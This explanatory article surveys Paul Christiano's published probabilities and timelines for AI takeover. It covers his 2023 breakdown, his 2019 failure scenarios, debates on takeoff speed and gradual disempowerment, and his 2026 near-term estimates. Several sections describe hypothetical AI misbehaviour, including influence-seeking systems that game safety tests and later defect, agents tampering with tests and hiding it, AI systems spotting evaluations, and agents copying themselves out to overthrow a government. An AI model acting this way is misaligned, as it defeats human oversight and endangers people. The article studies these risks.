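# Paul Christiano's probabilities and timelines for AI takeover

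## What Christiano estimated in 2023

Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. He has published several estimates of the probability that AI systems take control of the world from humans. The best-known set appeared on 27 April 2023 in *My views on "doom"*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building very capable AI at 46%. The post gives no calendar dates, but his later estimates do. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk at 4% over the next year. Two months later, Constantin (2026) reported a figure of about 10% in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

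Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and led alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until 2021. His work there helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. He left to do more theoretical work and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he was running when he wrote the 2023 post. He later joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. He keeps his government post but recuses himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

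Christiano uses "alignment" narrowly. He told Filan (2021), who hosts an interview podcast on AI risk, that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what people want. This doesn't depend on how competent the system is, so an aligned system can still fail. In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values govern the world and humans cannot stop them. A takeover does not have to kill anyone, and much of the confusion over Christiano's numbers comes from assuming that it does.

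### Why he wrote the post

The confusion started with *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless dated five days before the post. The hosts brought up the scenario described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned for years that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. According to TechRadar, Christiano answered that Yudkowsky expects an extremely fast transformation and that his own view was a little less extreme. He described a more gradual acceleration, then said that overall there might be up to "a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. In the same conversation, he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20%.

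Those remarks answer two different questions, but later reports did not always make that clear. The TechRadar headline turned the first into a flat 50% chance of doom. Hoffman, in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, introduced the episode to Bankless readers with the second, describing it as a 10 to 20% chance of misalignment leading to a catastrophic outcome and leaving out both the takeover and the deaths. Bove (2023) printed both remarks in full in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, but six days after Christiano had posted his clarification. Christiano explained in the comments that he had written the post largely because he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. One reader there was still surprised by the 46%, having thought that Christiano's figure was closer to 20%.

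In 2021 Christiano told Filan that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20% worse in expectation. That figure looks similar to his 2023 estimates, but it measures expected loss, which is the average share of humanity's potential lost across good and bad cases, weighted by their probability. He thought the loss would be close to 100% if alignment failed as badly as it could.

In the post, Christiano split "doom" into parts. He separated dying from having a bad future, since AI systems might take over and leave people alive. He treated takeover as only one kind of bad future, because people can ruin their prospects without any AI system seizing power. He also counted deaths soon after the arrival of AI, in a world sped up by new technology, even where AI systems do not do the killing.

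### The numbers as a sum

Most of the figures cover the ten years after the arrival of powerful AI, which Christiano defined as AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. The end date depends on when such AI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, for example, the period ends in 2040.

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
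| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover; 9% for other reasons |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other damage |

The 15% covers takeover before human cognitive labor is basically obsolete, so it is the risk from AI systems that people are still responsible for designing. The 7% covers a later stage, in which the systems humans built do not take over but build successors that do. Humans could therefore solve their own part of the alignment problem and still lose control to those successors.

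The rows overlap, so 22, 20 and 46 can't be meaningfully added. The 22% already includes deaths through takeover (11%), so the last row adds only the other 9 points of deaths, giving 22 + 9 + 15 = 46. In *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, Young (2023) collected two attempts to diagram these estimates and warned that the specific flows between outcomes were probably guesses. Guessing was unavoidable because Christiano never said, for instance, how the 11 points of takeover deaths divide between the systems humans build and the systems that come after.

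Of the 46 percentage points, 24 are for outcomes other than AI takeover. Nine of those are for mass death from causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism, either as a direct result of building AI or during the rapid change just after. For the other 15, Christiano's examples were humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, or making unwise commitments.

Christiano gave these outcomes the same 15% probability as a takeover by human-built systems. He had explained to Filan two years earlier why he would count such things among the risks of AI. He expected AI to speed everything up, so that changes which now take 20 to 50 years would take a couple of years and eventually a couple of months. A war that might otherwise have been centuries away could then arrive within a few years of the first powerful systems, and to people living through it, it would look like a war that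 AI caused. Christiano compared this to asking whether nuclear war is a risk of the industrial revolution. He thought it reasonable to count risks this way, provided one accepts that a great many of them then become "AI risks".

His other worry was about how people decide what they want. People are still arguing about how to live together and what to do with the future, and AI systems will change how they talk and think during that argument. If it goes wrong, there will be no one outside it to notice. A society that has drifted to bad values is content with them because they are its own, and it gets few chances to try again. Christiano said he would be scared to learn that the world with AI and the world without it would settle on different views of what is good, even without knowing which was right.

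Christiano's estimates imply that if takeover never happens (a 78% chance), the world still has about a 31% chance of ruining its future some other way. His list doesn't include this figure, which comes from dividing the 24 percentage points for ruin without takeover by the 78 for no takeover.

### Why half is not quite the chance of death after a takeover

One reader pointed out in the comments that dividing 11 by 22 does not strictly give the probability that a takeover kills most people. The 11% counts only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while Christiano gave no deadline for the 22%, which includes 7% for a takeover "some day further down the line". The numerator therefore omits any takeover that kills most people after the ten years. If those late deaths added another 3%, to use the reader's example, the ratio would be 14/22, or 64%, instead of 50%.

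When asked about the time limits, Christiano said that almost all of the takeover probability falls within ten years of powerful AI. He had not distinguished takeover within ten years from takeover at any time, and said his views were not precise enough to do so. The time limits therefore matter less, but they still matter because a takeover in year nine could lead to mass death in year twelve. It is safest to treat 50% as a minimum, probably not far below what he believed.

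Christiano used "most" to mean more than half of all humans, and he said the probability that most humans die was close to his estimate of the average fraction killed. It is not a probability of extinction, although in the last row he called his 9% for most people dying without a takeover an "additional extinction probability". When a commenter pressed him on the wording, he admitted that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two probabilities were about equal.

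Christiano thought the main reason anyone would survive a takeover was that AI systems might care about humans a small amount, whether from something like commonsense morality or from having complicated and messy values. A world run by such systems still seemed to him bad for people in expectation, and he said that whether the chance of everyone dying was 10%, 50% or 90% made little difference to his priorities.

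### What the percentages assume, and how precise they are

Another commenter asked whether the figures allowed for efforts to prevent the danger. Christiano answered that they did. They are all-things-considered estimates, so they already include the safety work, regulation and company caution that he expected people to attempt. He also gave a conditional estimate of about 50% for takeover if nobody made any effort to avoid it.

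Confusing a conditional probability with an overall one produces false disagreements, since a person who says 95% "unless society changes course" and a person who says 22% overall may expect much the same future. It can also produce false comfort, because the 22% depends on people trying to reduce the risk. If they stopped trying because the number reassured them, it would be too low.

Christiano said his estimate mostly reflected uncertainty about whether the problem is hard. Nobody knew, for example, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, or how much intellectual work AI systems would be doing before they could take over. He did not base the estimate on any particular line of research succeeding, including his own.

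Christiano's numbers were best guesses that he used to communicate a belief, with no calibrated model behind them. He said readers should treat them as having "0.5 significant figures". That is partly a joke, but taken literally, one significant figure is enough to distinguish 10% from 20%, while half a figure is enough to distinguish something like 10% from 30% and is too coarse to distinguish 15% from 22%. He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day, usually without any new evidence, so he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

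The podcast remarks and the post agree when estimates for the same question are compared. The "50/50 chance of doom" soon after human-level AI is a rounded version of the post's 46%, and the post's 11% for mass death through takeover falls within the 10 to 20% he gave on the podcast.

Christiano wrote that, of his estimates, only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI systems had much to do with his job. He described himself as "just a person who's thought about it a bit in passing" on everything else. He did not recommend deferring to the 15%, and definitely not to his other estimates.

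### When he expected it

Christiano gave dates in interviews. In the 2021 conversation with Filan, he gave a 5 to 10% chance that within ten years AI would greatly speed up most of what humans do and then take over most jobs. He put the chance at about 25% within twenty years and 50% within forty.

He was less uncertain about what would follow, and expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labor obsolete. He reasoned that the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system tends to halve in about a year. At the time this hardly mattered, because running twice as many neural networks did not produce much more of anything. Once AI systems stand in for workers and researchers, halving the cost is more like doubling the workforce, and he did not think bottlenecks were strong enough to hold back the next few doublings. He noted that Yudkowsky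 would see a good chance of the same transition taking only a month.

In October 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, asked him when AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures most of its light. Christiano said 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He called these cached numbers, six to nine months old and so about as old as the post, and thought the 40% might predate ChatGPT. They are still well above the estimates he had given Filan, even though those were for a less demanding achievement.

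Christiano based the 2030 figure on two roughly even chances. The first was that models a few generations beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would be smart enough to do human jobs. The second was that, if they were, they could do those jobs without a great deal of tedious work to gather data and reorganize offices. Together these gave about 25%, which he wanted to lower to allow for slowdowns, deliberate or otherwise. But he noticed that the same reasoning would suggest about 60% by 2040 rather than his 40%, and said he had "no idea" which he would endorse on reflection. He told Patel that all of the numbers were "pretty made up".

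A Dyson sphere is also a different threshold from powerful AI. Christiano took it to mean about a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which requires an enormous industrial build-up as well as clever software. He thought that reaching it by 2030 would require AI to be doing human jobs within three or four years, around 2027. Powerful AI should therefore come first, and its probability by 2030 should be somewhat above 15%. How far above depends on how strictly one reads "obsolete". Christiano expected AI labor to become valuable relative to human labor a couple of years before the Dyson sphere, but he expected AI to become able to do literally all human cognitive work only weeks or months before it.

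A 15% chance of such AI by 2030, times a 22% chance of takeover, gives 3.3%, a rough indication of what these views implied for the near term. Christiano never published this product, and it is only an illustration. It is the chance that the technology arrives by 2030 and a takeover follows at some point, possibly years later, so the chance of a takeover *by* 2030 could be lower. The figure could also be too low, because powerful AI comes before the Dyson sphere and because the calculation uses the same risk for an early arrival as for a late one, which is doubtful when an early arrival leaves less time to work on alignment. Doubling the risk for an early arrival, to 44%, would give 6.6%.

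## How control could be lost gradually

Christiano's 2023 post gives the probability of an AI takeover without describing how one would happen. Christiano (2019) had already tried to describe that in *What failure looks like*, a LessWrong post of 17 March 2019. He thought failure would probably not match the usual picture of a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else. In Part I, people hand more and more of society's decisions to systems that pursue measurable goals, and lose the ability to steer. In Part II, some of the systems turn out to be seeking power, and a sudden breakdown lets them keep it.

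Both parts assume that people have failed to solve alignment. Christiano told a commenter that in his median outcome, people solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe. This is consistent with the 22% probability of AI takeover he gave four years later.

### Part I: getting what can be measured

Trial and error works well when results come quickly and are easy to score. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not by trying far more strategies than people could, in institutions that already favor measurable targets.

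Reported crime is one of Christiano's examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 10,000 crimes a year and residents report half of them, so the official figure is 5,000. If the police prevent 1,000 crimes, the figure falls to 4,500. If they instead make reporting so tedious that residents report only 40% of crimes, the figure falls to 4,000, but nobody is safer. Training a system to lower the official figure therefore favors discouraging reports over preventing crimes.

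The city might notice and start asking residents how safe they feel. But training AI on their answers rewards anything that makes people feel safe, including hiding police failures from them. Christiano expected law enforcement to end up suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Companies pursuing profit would similarly end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. If investors tried to use their profits to change the world, their advisers might manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

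For a while, people can keep up by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. As the world grows more complex, that repair work also becomes too hard for human reasoning and has to be done by trial and error. That also requires a measurable goal, so the same problem recurs in the repair work. Eventually millions of systems, each pursuing something simple, resist large attempts at reform.

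Christiano thought that in the scenario he called "going out with a whimper", there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Much of the public would vaguely sense it, but their efforts at reform would be badly aimed. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion would be divided, because people really would be getting richer for a while and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

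Some commenters asked what AI adds to this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought it described something that had been happening since before machine learning existed. The researcher Tobias Baumann pointed out that organizations already pursue what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that the problem was not a necessary feature of AI. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. He added that overcoming this limit would, in some real sense, require solving alignment.

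### Part II: systems that seek influence

Influence-seeking behavior helps a system gain and keep power, whatever its final goal. Christiano's everyday examples were organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. They tend to spread unless competitors or deliberate efforts hold them back.

Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. Once the search reaches systems that understand the world, a system that wants influence will also score well, because a high score gets it deployed. In training, it can look the same as a system that simply wants to do the job.

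Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He worried because many different goals give a system reason to seek influence, while few match what its developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right behavior before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to raise its training score. However, if it still understands the goal imperfectly when it becomes that clever, making it slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as slightly improving its understanding. Overall he found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

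Testing for good behavior may not help, because if developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence. A careless test can make matters worse. Suppose a company tests 100 systems, 10 of them influence-seekers, and rejects any that misbehave. The influence-seekers study the test and all pass, while 9 of the 90 honest systems fail through clumsiness. Influence-seekers then make up 11% of the remaining systems, up from 10%.

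Christiano called efforts to suppress influence-seeking in AI systems "immune systems". They work only while whoever runs them understands more than the systems they are trying to control. When AI systems become more sophisticated than people, these efforts have to be automated as well, and training can also produce influence-seekers among the AI systems that carry them out.

Some systems would fail early and visibly. An automated company might disappear with its money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources and defend itself when people tried to shut it down. Christiano expected people to understand the general danger but to struggle to say how large it was, and prevention could be expensive. They might therefore wait for a clear warning. If they were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized failure that could serve as that warning. A series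 of successful fixes also wouldn't prove that the remaining systems were safe, since a patient influence-seeking system would still be behaving well.

The danger point comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from what Christiano called a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together. Until then, influence-seekers do best by being useful. After that, they may gain more from the control they would hold following a catastrophe. He thought the catastrophe would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery is hardest then. A few systems would fail in response to the shock, worsening the disturbance and pushing other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained on. Those systems would start failing too, and frightened people would make further mistakes.

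Ordinary complex systems can collapse in much the same way. But after this collapse, people would be left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of. Christiano also described a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. They might panic and respond strongly, but their response would depend on the same automated institutions.

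Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the systems would turn against humans at the same time. Those with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should have an incentive to police one another. He noted that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that such a failure doesn't need especially strong coordination, giving the example of China, where many military commanders became warlords in the same period in the early twentieth century. AI systems might also have reason not to wait, since humans could take back their influence. Ngo thought coordination would be difficult among systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries. When he reread the post later, he found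 it too vague about what would make a failure irrecoverable, such as AI control of armies or infrastructure, and became less confident in it.

### Robot armies and other omissions

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, thought Christiano's wording hid the role of force and could easily lead readers to conclude that no robot army seizes control in these scenarios. He cited a Vox article that described Part I as human irrelevance and treated "influence" in Part II as skill at persuading people. Shulman thought AI systems would end up controlling or creating military power that humanity could not resist even if united.

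Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake and that the word "influence", which he had meant to include control of the military, probably encouraged it. He also conceded that "lots of obvious destruction", his phrase for the outcome of Part II, was an understatement. But he did not want to put the army at the center of the story, because he expected failure before AI could win a clean war against a united humanity, and a story about such a war would make unity look like a solution when it would only delay failure.

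They disagreed more about Part I. Christiano thought developers could probably build systems that actually avoid killing people, for example by training them to choose actions whose predicted results look acceptable on video. He thought the trouble would come from facts too complicated for people to judge from any video. Shulman reminded him that he had written about systems that tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that a weaker AI could probably catch the early signs of tampering. He said he was describing the most likely failures, which, since he expected success, were near misses in which people had solved enough of alignment to prevent the most obvious disasters, at least for a while. Shulman thought such outcomes would be unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would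 eventually lose nearly everything.

Dai was more concerned about what the story leaves out. AI-driven propaganda could leave everyone effectively insane, or groups of people could settle space and build supposed utopias that were in fact terrible. AI systems might merge with one another so easily that a country could gain an advantage by letting a single system run its whole economy, and that system might then turn on humanity. Merging might also encourage AI systems to fix their values permanently before anyone had worked out what those values should be. The sudden takeover that Christiano set aside could also still happen, for example if plenty of computing hardware was already available when someone found the last missing idea.

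Christiano said the economy run by one AI and the sudden takeover would make his scenario worse. He called the others separate problems because they did not come from a failure of alignment. Dai thought this classification was backwards, because he saw mass propaganda as an extreme case of "getting what you measure". He also feared that a vivid story about one risk would draw attention away from the others. Christiano's 2023 estimates included risks of this kind, separately from takeover.

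### Slow takeoff and the doubling test

The 2019 story requires AI to be widely used before control is lost, which depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. In a 2018 post, *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

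Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). Four years of uneven growth at 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% would also double it. At 3% a year, the starting rate in Christiano's post, doubling takes about 23 years. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, which means eight years of growth averaging about 9% before growth reaches about 41%. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be far faster than any past growth of the world economy.

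Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and so usually comes first. AI that can make the economy grow by, say, 50% in a year should therefore come before AI that can double it in a year, and he thought the gap was likely to be years. This is why he said that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

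Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the post line by line (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but did not accept that it would have nearly as much effect. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the machinery of the human brain but nothing like a tenth of humanity's impact. Christiano's post had already answered that evolution did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still produced humans from something like a chimpanzee with fairly few genetic changes, so small changes in design can bring very large gains in ability. He expected economic growth to stay around 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

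Christiano and Yudkowsky also expected different warnings. In a slow takeoff, automated companies, police forces and armies would spread for years in public view. People would lose control across the whole economy, partly because they had come to depend on the automated systems. In a fast takeoff, Christiano thought the basic problems would be the same but would occur inside an AI laboratory, where few outsiders could see them. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be much to see even there. He thought a system that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would avoid suspicion by waiting to act until it could hide everything.

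The gradual loss of control in Part I could be over quickly, because Christiano told Shulman that he expected dangerous AI only shortly before an explosion of technological progress. A robot takeover might follow within something like a year. He had concentrated on Part I because he thought it covered the last moments when people could still prevent the outcome. He called Part I misleading in this respect, and thought the most misleading line was one about humanity's values surviving as a minor force while people spread through the stars.

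### Losing control before growth speeds up

Even if takeoff is gradual, economic growth may be a poor measure of it. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thought this could easily come before world economic growth speeds up to about 9% a year or more. Advances in AI would cause both, but each may depend on different AI abilities and take a different amount of time to follow.

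To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and companies have to design products and build factories. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run is useless for that, but it might be enough to guide a political faction. The system might not even need to take power. If people wrongly believed its safety training had worked, it would only have to help persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few researchers who disagreed. Governments in a cold war could also hoard their best AI, so its effects never reached the market.

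Kokotajlo used European colonialism as his historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thought it was already too late for others to change much about who would dominate. Yet growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay disputed this reading, arguing that the run-up to 1700, scaled down to modern speeds, was like US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7. A seven-year doubling is growth of about 10% a year, which meets Kokotajlo's own threshold. If the comparison is fair, the colonial case suggests that control can be lost early in an acceleration, and is weaker evidence that it can be lost before one begins.

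In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano was not convinced and still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano argued that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy one and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better version arrived. Kokotajlo did not claim to have proved the opposite, and he accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth took off. His argument still shows that ordinary growth figures don't prove safety.

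### Losing control without a takeover attempt

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, also commented on Christiano's 2019 post, suggesting that influence-seeking might take more computation than straightforward behavior, so training for efficiency could partly suppress it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described a danger that would remain even if no AI system sought power.

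They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because they depend on people. People can influence them by voting, striking or boycotting, but also simply by taking part. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labor for more than a century. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does the work instead, households stop receiving wages and companies produce for whoever still has money to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits likewise has little reason to give its citizens a say.

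People could lose control gradually without anyone planning it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses to competitors that don't, and people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two outcomes. In the milder one, which could look like an economic boom, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer meet their basic needs.

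Gradual disempowerment resembles Part I, and Kulveit and colleagues cited Christiano's 2019 work for the point that AI labor would be too fast and complex for people to oversee. Part II is very different because it requires systems with their own goals that behave well until a crisis and then stop behaving well. In gradual disempowerment, every system might do exactly what its owner asked, and there need be no crisis. A perfect test for influence-seekers would therefore remove the danger in Part II but not the danger of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. If people gradually lost control to systems that did as they were told, the outcome would probably belong with the other damage in Christiano's 2023 estimates, outside the 22% for takeover.

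Shulman's 2019 reply to Christiano applies here too, since people with well-aligned AI could use it to notice and reverse the problem. Kulveit and colleagues doubted that people would manage to coordinate. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of that profit on shaping laws and public opinion, and the people trying to stop them would have less money and bargaining power each year.

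## How the estimates changed by late 2026

Christiano's 2023 estimates count from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that happens. In 2026 he started giving estimates for fixed periods of one to three years. The first was in a footnote to his 9 September statement on joining the OpenAI board, attached to a warning that a rapid acceleration in AI could cause a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". As in 2023, he said the numbers were his own beliefs and did not come from a model.

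On 9 November, Christiano gave the first of three Hinton Lectures, an annual Toronto series organized by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that Christiano called the risk of a takeover within three years high. A week later, speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave new estimates for a single year.

| Date in 2026 | Outcome | Period | Probability | Condition |
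|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Loss of control | 1 year | 4% | None (all-things-considered) |
| 9 September | Loss of control | 3 years | 15% | None (all-things-considered) |
| 9 November | AI takeover | 3 years | "Something like a coin flip" | AI development continues as fast as possible |
| 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated |
| 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go full speed ahead |
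| 16 November | Superintelligence | 1 year | About 1 in 3 | Developers do not slow down |

Christiano's estimates of the three-year risk, 15% and then 50% two months later, are not directly comparable because only the first includes the chance that companies or governments slow AI down. He told the Toronto audience that he hoped the true risk was lower than 50% because governments might step in, though he thought it would still be "exceptionally high".

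The one-year estimates are easier to compare, but "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" is a loose phrase. September's 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. Christiano's tone had become much more urgent, and he probably thought the risk had risen, but the headline figure of "about 10%" makes the increase look more exact than it was.

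He used "takeover" in much the same sense as in 2023. In Toronto he explained that anyone trying to stop the AI systems, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after. Even if nobody did, he said, humans would no longer govern themselves.

### Why the danger could come so soon

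Christiano now considers the most urgent danger to be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and so produce better AI researchers. Once AI does all of that research, a better training method immediately gives a company more and better researchers, who can look for the next improvement.

Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first round of improvements takes 12 months and each round doubles the AI researchers' productivity. If each round is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third takes less than 7. If each is three times as hard, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow it.

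Christiano called the evidence very uncertain but thought the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. If so, the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nine years since the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. That would be more than 18 times the average pace over those years. He believed the result would be superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything.

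OpenAI had predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano thought full automation could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

Christiano also worried that reinforcement learning could turn AI systems against people. Developers use this method to train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. For example, an agent rewarded when its software passes a set of tests can earn that reward by writing better software, or by tampering with the tests and hiding what it did. Agents trained this way might learn to seek power, undermine human control and conceal their actions. Christiano had described similar influence-seeking behavior in 2019, but he now thought recent incidents had shown it was more than a theoretical possibility.

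An intelligence explosion would make alignment technically harder and leave people less time to work on it. Christiano expected that if people built superintelligence without much more robust alignment, they would permanently lose control of it, and most people could die. According to Patel, Christiano thought better grading of AI systems' work would help for the next few generations of models. But he didn't think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Several approaches together might do better, unless they all failed for the same reason. The remaining hope is that AI systems will work out how to align their successors during the explosion.

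### How a takeover might happen

Christiano described a concrete takeover scenario on the podcast, which the mathematician Häggström (2026) outlined in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. In this outline, a large group of an AI company's own agents gains effective control of the company and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies, each more capable than a human, take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the US government. Häggström compared the start to a much larger version of an incident earlier in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

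In the lectures, Christiano explained why a government might struggle to respond. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he expected such a system to recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If the government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing an AI attack or an abuse of power by the government or a technology company. The government would then be asking for drastic action from a public that disagreed about who the enemy was.

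Safety tests might give no warning, as Christiano had argued in 2019. He now said that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the tester wants.

Christiano thought a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience, so even one trained only in a data center could be very hard for humans to compete with or control. This is a possible answer to the objection that such a system would know too little about the physical world to defeat a government.

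Society's dependence on automation matters much less in the 2026 scenario than in the 2019 story, because the decisive steps happen inside one company, before most people have seen the systems involved. Christiano had expected this of a fast takeoff, which he used to consider less likely than a slow one.

### What changed between September and November

Christiano said in Toronto that the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people following AI closely. He said they had seen roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad happened. But most of those months came before his September statement, so they can explain only part of any later change in his estimates.

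The main new evidence came from mathematics. Constantin reported that Christiano pointed to hundreds of results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, covered his second lecture in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In that lecture, he argued that October's advances in mathematics surpassed those of the previous decade. He called them a "warning shot" and asked what would happen if machine learning research sped up in the same way.

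He thought machine learning could see a surge like the one in mathematics, because the two fields are similar. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts more money and attention, and the leading companies are trying hard to automate it. The weak point in the comparison is how researchers check their results. A computer can often check a formal proof quickly and cheaply, while testing a new way to train a large model can take a long and expensive experiment. The surge in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can produce difficult ideas, but weaker evidence that AI research will speed up by as much.

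Christiano also cited work by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Part of the podcast was about why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, as METR reported.

He did not expect progress to stop by itself. In the second lecture he said that there was "really no evidence" that it would slow down in the next four years, and that another ten years of progress was reasonably likely.

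### How much of the change comes from dates

Christiano's near-term estimates could have risen because he expects powerful AI sooner, because he thinks it will be more dangerous when it arrives, or both. If only the dates changed, and his 2023 estimate of a 22% takeover risk still applies once powerful AI arrives, then a 15% risk over three years would require about a 68% chance of powerful AI in that time (15 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.68). His 2023 forecasts implied a chance somewhat above 15% by 2030, so the chance of powerful AI would have to be up to four and a half times as high.

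If the dates had instead stayed the same, the chance of powerful AI would still be 15%, and a 15% chance of takeover would mean that powerful AI was certain to lead to takeover. Much of the increase must therefore come from earlier dates, but some could come from a higher risk of takeover once powerful AI exists. A 50% chance of powerful AI with a 30% risk of takeover gives 15%, and so does a 34% chance with a 44% risk.

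In November, Christiano gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance within a year if developers did not slow down. If the chance were the same in each of the following two years, it would reach about 70% over three years (1 − (2/3)³), which is close to the 68%. But the 70% assumes no slowdown, while the 15% allows for one. Allowing for a slowdown would lower the 70% and leave more of the increase to be explained by risk.

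Other forecasters' estimates give a rough check on the dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Christiano's three-year period ends about eight months into 2029. If the chance of an explosion is 20%, a 15% chance of takeover would require a 75% risk of takeover once the explosion happened. If the chance is 50%, the required risk falls to 30%.

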